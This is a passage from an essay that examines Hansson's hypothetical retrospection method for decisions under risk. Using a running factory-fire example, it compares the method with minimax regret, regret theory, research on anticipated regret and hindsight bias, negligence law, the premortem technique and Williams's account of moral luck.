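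Hansson takes the distinction he needs from a paper by the philosopher Michael Weber, "The Resilience of the Allais Paradox" (1998). Outcome regret is about how things turned out. Decision regret requires the person to think, looking back, that she had a reason at the time to choose otherwise. The investor feels only outcome regret. If he had turned the offer down because he disliked the adviser's tie, he would have grounds for decision regret, even if the company had gone bankrupt and his silly reason had saved him his money. In a hypothetical retrospection, the decision-maker should look only for decision regret. (What Bernard Williams called agent-regret, which a driver may feel after killing a child through no fault of his own, raises a separate problem about moral luck.)

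Weber's definition needs tightening before Hansson can use it. The investor had a reason to invest, since the company might boom. Almost every rejected option has something in its favour, so if any reason were enough, people would have grounds for decision regret about nearly everything they did. The reason must be strong enough that the person ought to have followed it. Even then, the choice may have been defensible, because Hansson asks whether it was permissible, not whether it was best. A factory owner who chose the alarm might conclude that the case for sprinklers had been slightly better, even given what he knew at the time, and regret his decision while still being able to defend it to his workers.

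Statisticians and economists have nevertheless built decision rules on outcome regret. In the factory case, these rules lead to different choices from Hansson's method and sometimes from each other.

### Minimax regret

The statistician Leonard Savage introduced the minimax regret rule in 1951. Regret here is a number that does not depend on anyone's feelings. An option's regret in a given state of the world, such as a fire, is how much worse it would turn out than the best option for that state. The rule is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest.

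The factory owner does best to buy nothing if there is no fire, and to buy sprinklers, losing 30, if there is one. The regret for each option, with or without a fire, is its loss minus the loss from the best option in that case.

| Alternative | Regret without fire | Regret with fire | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0 | 470 | 470 |
| Alarm | 1 | 71 | 71 |
| Sprinklers | 10 | 0 | 10 |

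The rule picks the sprinklers. TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) presents it under the misleading motto "Make decisions you will later not regret". The owner who buys sprinklers has a 99 per cent chance of regretting it, since that is the chance of no fire. The rule limits how large his regret can be, but not how likely it is.

Maximin also favors the sprinklers, but it can differ from minimax regret. Suppose an earthquake might destroy the factory, costing the owner 1,000 on top of whatever he has spent on protection. His worst loss is then 1,000 if he buys nothing, 1,001 with the alarm and 1,010 with sprinklers. Under maximin he should buy nothing, because of a disaster that none of the equipment could prevent. Under minimax regret, the earthquake adds regrets of only 0, 1 and 10, so the largest regrets stay the same and he should still buy sprinklers. This is an advantage of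 minimax regret, and economists have recently taken a new interest in it because maximin has implausible results in some of their problems.

But like maximin, minimax regret ignores probabilities, so it would recommend sprinklers even if the chance of a fire were one in a million. In *Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) identified his views with those of the "personalistic Bayesians", who use a person's own degrees of belief as probabilities, and he no longer thought minimax rules well founded.

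Hansson would object to how the rule measures regret. After a fire, it assigns the owner of the alarm a regret of 71 because sprinklers would have been better in that case. The owner did not know there would be a fire. In a hypothetical retrospection, he may reply that a fire was very unlikely and that he needed the money for something else, but the table does not include these reasons.

### Regret theory

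Regret theory does use probabilities. Its inventors wanted to explain why people often fail to maximise expected utility when they choose between gambles. David Bell suggested in *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty* (1982) that the problem might be that outcomes were described only by the money a person ends up with. Someone who learns that another option would have paid more may also feel a sense of loss, and may be willing to give up some money to avoid that feeling. The economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden published a similar theory the same year.

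Suppose someone chooses between options A and B. In state *j*, which has probability $p_j$, A gives her a utility of $a_j$ and B gives her $b_j$. Loomes and Sugden assume that if she chooses A, she ends up with $a_j + R(a_j - b_j)$. The function R subtracts something for regret if B would have been better and adds something for rejoicing if it would have been worse. If she chooses B, she ends up with $b_j + R(b_j - a_j)$. She compares the two expected totals and prefers A if

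$$\sum_j p_j\,Q(a_j - b_j) > 0, \quad\text{where}\quad Q(d) = d + R(d) - R(-d)$$

If R is always zero, Q(d) equals d and she maximises expected utility. Loomes and Sugden assume that Q grows more than proportionally with d, so one difference of 20 counts for more than two of 10.

This assumption can explain the Allais paradox, which the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. In the usual version, people choose between $1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many take the certain million. But when offered an 11 per cent chance of $1 million or a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, many of the same people choose the chance of $5 million. No assignment of utilities makes both choices maximise expected utility. According to regret theory, someone who gambles in the first case and gets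 nothing will regret giving up a certain million. In the second case, if the two gambles are drawn independently, someone who gets nothing would probably have got nothing from the other gamble either, so she has less to regret.

Applying the theory to the factory means comparing the alarm with the sprinklers. The alarm is better by 9 if there is no fire, and the sprinklers are better by 71 if there is. Loomes and Sugden do not give a formula for Q, so the table uses three simple ones. Each entry is the weighted difference multiplied by its probability.

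| Weight of a difference d | For the alarm (no fire) | For the sprinklers (fire) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| d (expected utility) | 8.9 | 0.7 | Alarm |
| d² | 80.2 | 50.4 | Alarm |
| d³ | 722 | 3,579 | Sprinklers |

The choice switches to the sprinklers when the exponent rises above about 2.2, because the single large difference then outweighs the 99 to 1 odds against a fire. Minimax regret picks the sprinklers because it ignores the odds. Regret theory with a cube takes the odds into account but still picks the sprinklers, because cubing magnifies 71 far more than 9.

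An economist can try to measure the owner's exponent to predict what he will do. But the exponent describes how strongly he reacts to missing out, which has no bearing on what he owes his workers. If he bought the alarm and his more anxious neighbour bought sprinklers, neither could justify his decision to injured workers by citing his exponent.

Another difficulty arises when other people bear the harm. The example puts injuries and money on one scale, but a callous owner might care about the workers' burns only because he would have to pay compensation. He would then expect to regret very little after a fire, and regret theory would correctly predict that he buys nothing. Under Hansson's method, he must judge whether his choice was acceptable, and his lack of remorse doesn't show that it was.

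### Circles and changing menus

Regret theory allows preferences to go round in a circle. Suppose exactly one of a factory's three machines will break down next year, and each is equally likely to be the one. The owner can buy one of three maintenance contracts, which leave him with these costs:

| Contract | Machine 1 fails | Machine 2 fails | Machine 3 fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 10 | 20 |
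| Y | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| Z | 20 | 0 | 10 |

Every contract gives him an equal chance of paying 0, 10 or 20, so if he maximises expected utility, he does not mind which he gets. But if he squares the differences between contracts, he prefers Y to X. X is better than Y by 10 if machine 1 or 2 fails, and Y is better than X by 20 if machine 3 fails, and 400 is more than 100 + 100. By the same arithmetic, he prefers Z to Y, and X to Z.

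These preferences break transitivity, which requires that someone who prefers Z to Y and Y to X also prefer Z to X. The standard objection is that a salesman could exploit someone who has them. If he holds X, he will pay a little to exchange it for Y, a little more to exchange Y for Z, and more again to get X back.

Loomes and Sugden denied that such preferences are irrational. In their theory, the value of an option depends on what the person gave up for it, which is different in each pair. Sugden (1993), in *An axiomatic foundation for regret theory*, sets out axioms much like those from which Savage derived expected utility, but without transitivity. For choices among more than two acts, he lets the preference between any two depend on what else is on offer. An owner who sees all three contracts at once therefore need not follow his preferences between pairs. Because the contracts are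 symmetrical, he could reasonably treat them as equally good, and then he would have no reason to pay the salesman. It is less certain that people choose in circles because of regret. Experimenters have found some cycles of the predicted kind, but fewer when they displayed the choices slightly differently.

Minimax regret has a related defect, since an option the owner will refuse can change his choice between the others. Suppose a fireworks maker offers to rent part of the factory. The owner would gain 80 if there were no fire and lose 1,000 if there were one. Accepting has the largest possible regret, 970, so he will refuse. But without a fire, the best he could have done is now to gain 80, so his regret is 81 with the alarm and 90 with sprinklers. These are now the largest regrets for the two options, so under the rule he should buy the alarm. If the fireworks maker withdraws the offer,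 the owner should go back to sprinklers.

In Hansson's method, a missed alternative counts against a choice only if the chooser ought to have taken it or at least had a good moral reason to. An owner who bought sprinklers can imagine that there was no fire and that he missed out on 90 by turning down the fireworks maker. This does not count against his choice, because renting to the fireworks maker would have endangered his workers.

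Removing an option can still change Hansson's verdict. Suppose the factory has two halls and the owner can protect one or both for the same price. Protecting only one would be indefensible, since leaving the other workers exposed saves nothing. But if the supplier can equip only one hall, protecting one may be acceptable. This change in verdict seems right, and the owner can explain it to the workers in the unprotected hall. Evaluating a choice against its alternatives has to allow some changes of this kind.

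Judgments about which choice is harder to defend can also form a circle. Suppose the columns in the table of contracts are instead three workers, Anna, Boris and Clara, and the entries are the losses each is certain to suffer under three shift plans, X, Y and Z. If the owner thinks one person's loss of 20 is more serious than two people's losses of 10, he will find X harder to defend than Y, because Clara could complain that Y would have spared her 20. He will also find Y harder to defend than Z, and Z harder to defend than X. Hansson's method does not prevent this, since it takes the owner's moral views as given. The circle usually matters less than it does for regret theory, because the method first sorts options into acceptable and unacceptable ones, and all three plans might be acceptable. If none is, comparing all three at once gives a tie, because under each plan somebody loses 20 more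 than under one of the others.

### What anticipated regret does to choices

In psychology, Zeelenberg (1999) defines regret as the emotion we feel when we realise or imagine that our present situation would have been better if we had acted differently. This includes regret about outcomes, which people can feel before they choose by imagining the result. Hansson would hardly need his method if such regret worked as a moral guide, but experiments show that regret also depends on features of a choice that have little to do with how good it was.

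One such feature is whether the person acted or did nothing. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky (1982) asked people to compare two investors. Paul owned shares in company A, considered switching to company B and decided against it. George owned shares in company B and switched to company A. Each now finds that he would be $1,200 richer with shares in B. When asked who felt more regret, 92 per cent said George, although both men hold the same shares and missed the same gain.

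Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron (1990) found something similar when they asked people about vaccinating a child. In their scenario, a disease would kill 10 in 10,000 children, and a vaccine would prevent it but could itself cause deaths. Many participants would vaccinate only if the vaccine killed clearly fewer than 10 in 10,000, perhaps because they expected to feel worse about causing a death than about failing to prevent one. A factory owner with the same feelings has a reason to leave things as they are, even though his workers would be burned just as badly.

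Regret can also depend on when people look back. Thomas Gilovich and Victoria Medvec (1995) argued that people regret their actions more in the short term but their inactions more in the long term. If so, an owner who asks how much he would regret doing nothing could get one answer for next month and another for ten years from now. Hansson's method can also give different verdicts at different dates, but only because more has happened in the branch by the later date.

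Regret also depends on what people find out. Zeelenberg and Pieters (2007), in *A Theory of Regret Regulation 1.0*, describe an experiment by Camille and colleagues (2004), who had people choose between gambles and measured their emotional reactions to the results. Sometimes participants learned only what their own gamble had paid, and sometimes also what the rejected gamble would have paid. Healthy participants showed regret in their ratings and took it into account in their choices. Patients with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, a brain region behind the eyes, did neither and seemed to choose by expected value alone. Such patients are rare, so studies of them are small, but later brain scans also suggested that this region is involved in regret.

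Zeelenberg and Pieters conclude that people anticipate regret mainly when a decision is hard and important and they expect to learn soon how both options turned out. A person may therefore avoid regret only because he never learns the outcome. Hansson's investor would have felt no regret if he had never heard of the company again, and a manufacturer who sells a product abroad and never learns whom it injured will have few regrets. Hansson's method requires the manufacturer to imagine the injury whether or not he would ever hear of it.

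Hansson claims that imagined hindsight can improve decisions. Simonson (1992) found that it can change them. Consumers who were asked to consider, before choosing, how much they might regret their choice were more likely to buy well-known brands instead of generic products, but nothing suggests that they chose better. Shefrin and Statman (1985) had seen the same tendency towards the conventional option among investors. Someone who loses money on IBM shares can treat the loss as an act of God, but if the shares were in an obscure company, he blames himself.

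Hansson's short rule for risk managers, to choose what they could defend after an accident, could have the same effect. A manager may take it as advice to do what everyone else in the industry does to avoid blame. Zeelenberg and Pieters report that people feel less regret the more justifiable their decision was, and custom is an easy justification. In the factory example, an owner who wants to avoid regret will probably buy whatever similar factories have. Under Hansson's method, the owner has to defend the custom too. If similar factories have no alarms, he must ask whether he could tell an injured worker that this was a good enough reason for not having them. Nobody seems to have tested whether people who follow the method would take this extra step or stop at the custom, as the consumers did.

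### Choosing what one knows one will regret

The philosopher Lloyd Humberstone argued in "You'll Regret It" (1980) that doing something one is certain to regret need not be irrational, as it would be if regret were a sign of having chosen badly. Zeelenberg and Pieters retell his argument with a bet on the Netherlands beating Brazil in a World Cup final. If a woman stakes 10 euros and loses, she will regret having wasted the money. If she wins, she may regret not having staked more. She can therefore know in advance that she will regret the bet whatever happens.

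If she bets any amount between nothing and everything she has, she is certain to regret it, because she will wish she had bet more if the Netherlands win and nothing if they lose. To avoid certain regret, she must either not bet at all, which she will regret only if they win, or bet all her money, which she will regret only if they lose. Yet betting 10 euros that she can afford to lose is perfectly sensible if she likes the odds. She will regret the outcome in either branch, but she can defend the bet in both and has no reason to blame herself, since she did not know whether the Netherlands would win.

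In "A Bias of Rationality" (1981), Paul Weirich gave a different argument that it can be rational to do what one knows one will regret, and Hansson finds both arguments convincing. The case of Jill, the doctor with three drugs, shows that this can happen outside betting too. She is right to prescribe the safe drug A, but when she learns which of the other two would have cured her patient, she will wish she had prescribed that one. Minimax regret also favors A, since its largest regret is 10, compared with 200 for B or C.

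Expected regret can sometimes be a good reason to do something, as when a friend warns us that we will regret drinking too much. Hinchman (2017), in *What on Earth Was I Thinking*, discusses the philosopher Michael Bratman's idea about how people stick to their plans. Suppose a pianist intends to drink only one glass of wine before a concert, but at dinner she would rather have a second. In Bratman's view, expecting to be glad afterwards that she kept to her plan gives her a reason to resist the second glass.

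Hinchman writes of looking back with "fair regret". The word "fair" matters because an expected regret counts against a plan only if the person would have good grounds for it, so she has to judge those grounds before she can use the regret as a reason. The pianist has good grounds because she already knows what a second glass will do to her playing, but the woman who bets 10 euros has none. Bratman uses imagined hindsight to explain why a person should carry out a plan when she is tempted to drop it, whereas Hansson uses it to choose between plans.

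Richard Jeffrey proposed a criterion, ratifiability, in which a person looks back on her decision but regret plays no part. An option is ratifiable if it still has the highest expected utility once she takes into account what her having chosen it tells her about the world. Suppose a burglar is good at predicting which of two warehouses an owner will guard. If the owner decides to guard the northern one, his decision is a sign that the burglar will go to the southern one, so he would do better to guard the southern one. The reverse is also true, so neither option is ratifiable. Hansson aptly describes Jeffrey's criterion as hypothetical retrospection applied to probabilities, but the owner looks back only from the moment of decision, before any branch has unfolded. In the factory example, buying a fire alarm is no evidence about whether there will be a fire, so Jeffrey's criterion agrees with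 expected utility.

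## Knowledge at the time of choice and the danger of hindsight bias

Under a rule that can be called the information constraint, a choice must be judged, even from a later viewpoint, by what the chooser was justified in believing when she made it. Facts that emerge after the choice count neither for nor against her, unless they bear on whether she had good grounds for her beliefs.

Without the rule that a decision is judged by what the person knew when making it, the method would reduce to avoiding regret about outcomes. So it matters what a person counts as having known, and whether people can follow the rule.

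### What the chooser was justified in believing

Hansson variously describes the knowledge that counts in a retrospection as what the agent "then knew", as the information available at the time, and, in his final summary, as what the agent "was justified in believing". These descriptions can give different verdicts. Suppose a fire inspector writes to a factory owner that his wiring is dangerous, and the owner never opens the letter. He does not know about the wiring, but the information is available to him, and he has no good grounds for believing that the wiring is sound. Another owner hires an electrician, who gives him a forged certificate. A different electrician would have found the fault, but this owner had good reason to trust the one he hired. The justified-belief wording gives the right verdict in both cases, since only the second owner can plead ignorance.

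The 2007 paper gives no explicit standard for how much a person has to find out before choosing. The natural standard is what a careful person in the same position would have found out, given the stakes and how hard it was to ask. If Jill, the doctor choosing among three drugs, had skipped a cheap test that would have revealed her patient's fatal allergy, her not knowing about it would have been a poor defence.

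Part of this standard follows from the method itself, because a person can choose to find out more. The factory owner can list "have the wiring inspected, then decide" as an alternative beside the alarm and the sprinklers, and ask whether he could defend not having done it after an electrical fire. He also can't protect himself by staying ignorant, since he would have to defend that choice too. But this works only if he thinks of an inspection. If he doesn't, we have to ask again whether a careful person would have.

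### When an accident casts doubt on the estimate

The outcome may still count in one way. As Hansson notes, an accident gives the chooser a reason to doubt that she was justified in thinking it so improbable. The strength of that reason depends on how much she trusted the estimate.

Suppose the owner puts the chance of a fire at 1 in 1,000, but admits a 5 per cent chance that he has badly misjudged it and the true figure is 1 in 50. (These numbers are invented.) If a fire breaks out, the probability that he misjudged it is, by Bayes' theorem,

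$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.02}{0.05 \times 0.02 + 0.95 \times 0.001} = \frac{0.00100}{0.00195} \approx 0.51$$

The fire should therefore raise his doubt about the estimate from 5 per cent to 51 per cent. This gives him a reason to re-examine how he arrived at the figure, but it does not show that he was to blame, because a careful estimate can also be wrong. Whether he is to blame depends on what he finds.

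Imagining a fire gives the owner no new evidence about the wiring, but he can do this calculation before he decides. It shows that the overall chance of a fire is 0.00195, about twice his estimate, and that slightly more than half of that chance comes from the possibility that the estimate is wrong. Both results follow from what he already believed, though he may never have put those beliefs together. If he can foresee having to tell his workers, "My figure was probably wrong," he has a reason to check the figure now.

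### Foreseeability in the law of negligence

Courts work with a similar constraint. Someone is negligent if he fails to take reasonable care against harm that a reasonable person would have foreseen. *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability* explains that the court should judge the defendant by how reasonable his conduct was, not by its outcome, so jurors have to put themselves in his position at the time.

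The English case *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954) illustrates the rule. In 1947 a spinal anaesthetic left two patients paralysed. The hospital had stored the glass ampoules of anaesthetic in phenol, a disinfectant, which seeped in through cracks too fine to see. The Court of Appeal found no negligence because nobody knew in 1947 that this could happen, and Lord Denning warned against looking at a 1947 accident through 1954 spectacles. By 1951 a textbook had described the danger, and a hospital that continued the practice after that could not have defended itself on the ground that the danger was unknown.

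The legal standard differs from Hansson's in whose understanding counts. In *Vaughan v Menlove* (1837), a man built a hayrick close to his neighbour's cottages. People warned him that it might catch fire, and he said he would chance it. The rick burned, and the fire spread to the cottages. His lawyers argued that he had honestly followed his own best judgement, but the court held him to the caution of a man of ordinary prudence.

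He also fails Hansson's standard, because after those warnings he wasn't justified in thinking the haystack safe. The law and Hansson's standard would give different verdicts on a man who couldn't understand the warnings. He might have been as careful as he could be, but the law would still make him pay, because somebody has to bear the loss and it would be unfair to leave it with the neighbour. A person deciding what to do has only her own understanding to work with, so Hansson has less reason than the law to expect more of her.

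A court also takes up the question only after something has gone wrong, when everybody in the room knows what happened.

### How well people set outcomes aside

In *Hindsight Bias*, Roese and Vohs (2012) describe the bias as involving an inability to recapture the uncertainty people felt before an event. They count more than 800 scholarly papers on it, with evidence from many countries and from both young and old people.

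Research on hindsight bias began with the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff's 1975 paper *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, which a medical journal reprinted as a classic (Fischhoff, 2003). Fischhoff had students read short passages about unfamiliar events, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and estimate from each passage how probable each of four possible outcomes had been. Some students read only the passage. For the others, he added a sentence stating that one of the outcomes had occurred. He chose that outcome at random, so most of these reports were false. For the Gurkha war, the average estimates in one group of students were as follows.

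| Outcome | Estimate by students told nothing | Estimate by students told it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate, peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across the passages, and in every one the students who believed that an outcome had happened gave it a higher probability, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The students also read the evidence differently. Those who believed that the British had won attached great importance to the fact that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses, while those who believed that the Gurkhas had won thought it hardly relevant.

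Raising an estimate after learning the outcome does not by itself prove a bias. Fischhoff points out that someone who knows of four similar wars, two of them won by the Gurkhas, may properly raise his estimate above 50 per cent when he hears of another Gurkha victory. The owner who doubts his figure after a fire does the same. Also, nobody knows the correct probability that the British would win in 1814.

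His next experiment avoids this difficulty. He told 80 students the outcome but asked them to answer as they would have if they had not known it. The correct answer, at least on average, is what students who really did not know the outcome estimated. The students still overestimated the reported outcome in 13 of 16 cases, by an average of 9.2 points, not significantly less than the earlier 10.8. In a third experiment, 94 students guessed what other students, who did not know the outcome, had answered, and the gap was 8.7 points. Under the information constraint, someone looking back on her own choice has to do almost exactly the second task, and a juror has to do the third.

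Attempts to repeat these findings have had mixed results. FORRT, a network of researchers that keeps records of replications, lists three attempts to replicate the 1975 paper in *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*. Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found a substantial effect of 0.60 standard deviations. The other two attempts failed, though FORRT describes them in such similar words that they may be one study. In the better documented of the two, *Hindsight Bias* (2025), Seda and colleagues repeated the same experiment with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference between people who knew the outcome and those who did not. When they pooled all their comparisons, they found an effect of 0.12, a fifth of the size Chen and colleagues found. The bias probably exists, since much other research has found it, but it may not always be as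 large as in Fischhoff's classroom experiments.

People also judge the quality of a decision by its result, even when they have no reason to revise any probability. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked students to assess medical decisions and gambles. In one case, a surgeon performs a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and lengthen his life, but that kills 8 per cent of patients. The man recovers in one version and dies in the other. In both, the students knew the 8 per cent figure and understood that they had all the relevant information the surgeon had. They still rated the thinking as better, and the decision-maker as more competent, when the result was good. The first of the five studies had only 20 participants, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) reports the same effect in a replication with 692.

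Outcome bias threatens Hansson's method more directly than hindsight bias does, because writing down the probability beforehand does not prevent it. The students were given the probability and still showed the bias.

In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) tested whether jurors do any better. They adapted an American case in which a flood had damaged property beside a river. One group, acting as participants in an administrative hearing, considered whether a city should pay someone to watch a bridge in winter in case of flooding. Another group, acting as jurors after a flood, considered the same evidence and decided whether the city had been negligent in not hiring someone. The instructions set the threshold for taking this precaution at a 10 per cent chance of a flood.

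Only 24 per cent of the people deciding beforehand wanted the precaution, but 57 per cent of the jurors found the city negligent for not taking it. One would expect fewer people to find negligence than to recommend the precaution, since negligence is the harsher judgement. According to *When a Jury Easily Predicts the Past* (2023), from Temple Law School and Stetson University, a judge warned the jurors in a third group at the end that it is hard to judge how likely an event was once one knows that it happened, but the warning made almost no difference.

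The Jury Expert, a magazine for trial consultants, describes a similar result from Hastie and colleagues (1999). Of the people who learned that a train had crashed and spilled toxic material, 67 per cent called the railway negligent for running it, while 33 per cent of those who judged beforehand would have stopped the railway from operating.

### Whether an imagined disaster has the same effect

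These findings suggest an objection to Hansson's approach. He tells the decision-maker to imagine a fire and then judge herself only by what she knew before it. Fischhoff's students and the mock jurors had much the same instruction, and it hardly helped them. If she can't follow it either, she will condemn reasonable choices and buy too much protection. Searching for the branch that is hardest to defend increases this risk because it makes her focus on terrible outcomes. Earlier research cited in *Moral judgments of risky choices* (Parkinson and Byrne, 2017) found that people blame a decision-maker more the worse the outcome is.

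Imagining an event can also make it seem more likely. In a study by John Carroll (1978), people who had imagined Jimmy Carter winning the 1976 presidential election rated his victory as more probable than did people who had imagined Gerald Ford winning. A factory owner who spends an hour picturing a fire may end up with a higher estimate of its probability without having learned anything new about the risk.

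But the decision-maker only supposes that there will be a fire, and the objection assumes that supposing an outcome affects people in the same way as knowing it. In Parkinson and Byrne's own experiments, participants judged John, who has to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 for certain, and the other has a one in three chance of saving everybody and a two in three chance of saving nobody. In the first experiment, 207 people judged John on the supposition that things would turn out well or badly. In the second, 173 people learned how things had turned out. The two sets of judgements differed little.

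This supports the objection only weakly. No group judged John without an outcome in mind, so we cannot tell from the experiments how much supposing or knowing an outcome changed people's judgements. Parkinson and Byrne also think their data count against a simple outcome bias. When the programmes were described in terms of deaths, participants who knew the result blamed John more for choosing the programme under which 400 people were certain to die than for gambling and losing all 600.

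This preference for the gamble disappeared when the same programmes were described in terms of lives saved. Wording can influence a decision-maker's judgement in the same way. After an imagined fire, the owner who bought the alarm can say that it prevented four fifths of the harm or that a fifth of the harm still happened. It would help him to test his defence in both versions, because if the choice seems defensible in only one, the wording is probably the reason.

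An older experiment by Paul Slovic and Fischhoff (1977) compares supposing with knowing more directly. People read about scientific studies, and some learned that the first trial had produced a certain result, while others considered that result only as a possibility. Those who took it as a fact were more confident that later trials would repeat it. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* records a successful replication by Chen and colleagues with 608 people and an effect of 0.40. If this carries over to accidents, an imagined fire will distort the owner's judgement less than a real one, but nobody has shown that it causes no distortion.

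Hansson's method also reduces the bias by having the decision-maker consider all the other branches when she judges her choice from inside one of them. Slovic and Fischhoff found that people were less swayed by a result if they also had to consider how the opposite result could have come about. Hal Arkes and colleagues (1988) found that neuropsychologists judging a diagnosis showed less hindsight bias when they first gave a reason for each possible diagnosis. The owner who imagines a fire has to remember that a fire was unlikely and that the money for sprinklers could have repaired a dangerous machine. The mock jurors, by contrast, heard about one flood and were not prompted to consider the winters without one.

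This safeguard is uneven, because a fire makes a much stronger impression than a year in which nothing happens. The owner can add another by writing down his estimate, and his reasons for it, before he imagines anything, because he cannot rely on his memory of them. In 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students how likely various results of President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union were. Weeks or months later, the students remembered having given higher probabilities than they had to the events they believed had happened. A written figure would have corrected them. A written record does not reduce outcome bias, for which the best remedy may be to ask somebody who has not been imagining fires whether his written reasons are good enough.

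Hansson wants choices that are morally acceptable, which is a different aim from avoiding lawsuits. Hindsight bias in the rehearsal could help with lawsuits. If the people who judge an accident afterwards will be biased, a choice that seems acceptable in a biased rehearsal will also seem acceptable to them. But a city that pays for a bridge watcher only because it fears biased jurors may be taking the money from something that would do more good.

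Hindsight bias also casts doubt on Hansson's hope that his method can help people agree about controversial risks. He leaves open whether it can, but he is encouraged that after accidents people mostly argue about who should have prevented them and seldom about what should have been done. Hindsight bias would produce the same agreement. Once the bridge has flooded the neighbourhood, everybody can see that someone should have been watching it, including many who would have voted against paying for a watcher. If people agreed in advance because they had imagined a flood, they might be making the same mistake.

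### Whether looking back adds anything

The opposite worry is the redundancy objection, to which Hansson replied that imagined hindsight adds no new knowledge but makes reflection more serious and concrete. The two objections together are hard for him to answer, because imagining the fire is a waste of time if it leaves the owner's verdict unchanged, and looks like a bias if it changes the verdict but not the owner's reasons.

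Hansson can avoid this difficulty by distinguishing between the reasons a person has and the reasons she has thought of. The owner may know that the night shift locks the back door and that smoke rises through the stairwell, but not connect the two until he pictures a fire at two in the morning. His verdict then changes because of something that was relevant all along, although he has learned nothing new. Sidgwick's champagne drinker has the same problem as the owner, since he foresees the headache but does not give it enough weight.

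This suggests a way to tell a real improvement in judgment from a bias. The owner should trust his new verdict if he can name a consideration he had overlooked and it still seems important when he is no longer thinking about flames. If he can say only that the fire was horrible to imagine, he should return to his old verdict.

In "Back to the Future" (1989), Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington tested whether people come up with more reasons for an event when they treat it as having happened. They used the term prospective hindsight for explaining a future event as if it had already occurred. Their experiments separately varied whether the event was in the past or the future and whether it was certain or merely possible. Timing made little difference, but certainty made a large one. People who explained an event presented as certain wrote longer explanations, with more references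 to specific happenings, such as a particular action someone took, and fewer to general conditions.

This supports only part of what Hansson recommends. Supposing that there definitely is a fire seems to help the owner, because he then thinks of the locked door and not just of old buildings in general. Looking back on the fire seems to matter much less. He might do as well by supposing that there will certainly be a fire next March and asking how it will start. Looking back could still help him judge his choice, though Mitchell and her colleagues did not study this. An owner who imagines explaining himself to an injured worker has to put his reasons into words for someone who can object to them.

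The psychologist Gary Klein turned prospective hindsight into a technique for project teams, the premortem, which he described in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2007. Before a project starts, its leader announces that it has failed completely. Each team member separately writes down every reason for the failure they can think of, and the team then uses the lists to improve the plan. Part of the benefit is that people who would not dare to criticise a plan may be willing to explain its imagined failure.

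Klein cited the 1989 experiments as showing that prospective hindsight makes people 30 per cent better at correctly identifying the reasons for future outcomes, and others have often repeated the figure. But Mitchell and her colleagues compared the explanations people gave, and a longer explanation need not be more accurate. Someone asked to explain a fire that is assumed to be certain might list three more causes than they otherwise would, all far-fetched.

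Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins (2010) later tested the premortem itself. They had people evaluate a plan for dealing with a flu epidemic, either by a premortem or by another method such as listing the plan's advantages and disadvantages. Confidence in the plan fell most among those who did the premortem. That is an improvement if people are usually too confident in their plans, as much other research suggests. But the premortem could also have lowered confidence simply because imagining an outcome makes it seem more likely, as it did for Carroll's voters. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to use plans whose real chances of success they knew, and check whether the premortem brought people's estimates closer to those chances.

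A premortem is also narrower than Hansson's method. The team looks for the causes of a failure and need not ask whether it was wrong to run the risk or who would suffer from it. The team also imagines only failures. In a premortem on the sprinklers, it would think of blocked pipes and a pump without power. It would probably not think of the branch in which the sprinklers work, no fire breaks out, and a worker loses a hand in a machine that the owner could not afford to repair after buying the sprinklers.

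## Moral luck: when the outcome seems to justify the choice

Experiments on hindsight and outcome bias show that people let a result affect how they judge a choice, but not that doing so is always wrong. In "Moral Luck" (1976, revised 1981), Bernard Williams argued that some choices can be justified only by their results. If he is right, judging such a choice by what the chooser knew beforehand misses the most important thing about it.

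### The painter who leaves his family

In the revised essay, which the website Information Philosopher reproduces, Williams imagines a painter loosely modelled on Paul Gauguin. The painter leaves his family for Tahiti because he thinks he can really live as an artist only there. He is not indifferent to them and knows they will suffer, but he cannot know whether he will paint anything good.

According to Williams, only success would give the painter grounds for thinking that he was right to go. Any justification therefore comes after the choice, although we normally expect a person to have his reasons when he chooses.

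Williams considers whether a moral rule could justify the painter in advance. A rule that great artists may neglect their families would not help, because the painter does not yet know whether he is great. If the rule covered anyone convinced of his greatness, it would reward self-delusion. If it required his conviction to be reasonable, he would need a way to check it, and Williams asks mockingly whether he should consult professors of art.

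It also matters how the painter fails. If an injury on the way to Tahiti ends his painting, he has left for nothing, but this does not prove him wrong, since nobody will know what he would have painted. He is proved wrong only if he gets his chance and lacks the gift. Williams calls luck that belongs to the project itself intrinsic and all other luck extrinsic. The painter needs both kinds to succeed, but only bad intrinsic luck shows that he should not have gone.

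Intrinsic luck may depend on another person. In Tolstoy's novel, Anna Karenina leaves her husband and son for Vronsky, and her relationship with him cannot meet the demands she has to make of it. Williams counts this as an intrinsic failure, although its causes lie partly in Vronsky. If Vronsky had died in an accident, her hopes would have gone unfulfilled, but his death would not have shown that they were mistaken.

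Williams limits his claim to decisions that shape the life from which a person later judges them. A successful painter's life gets much of its meaning from his work, so he cannot fundamentally regret leaving his family to pursue it. A failed painter has nothing to weigh against what he did to his family. After an ordinary decision, someone who deliberated well but was unlucky can stand by her choice, which for Williams means that she finds nothing to learn from the case and would decide the same way next time. This makes sense for a factory owner, who will make many more decisions about safety, but the painter leaves his family only once.

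### Nagel's kinds of luck

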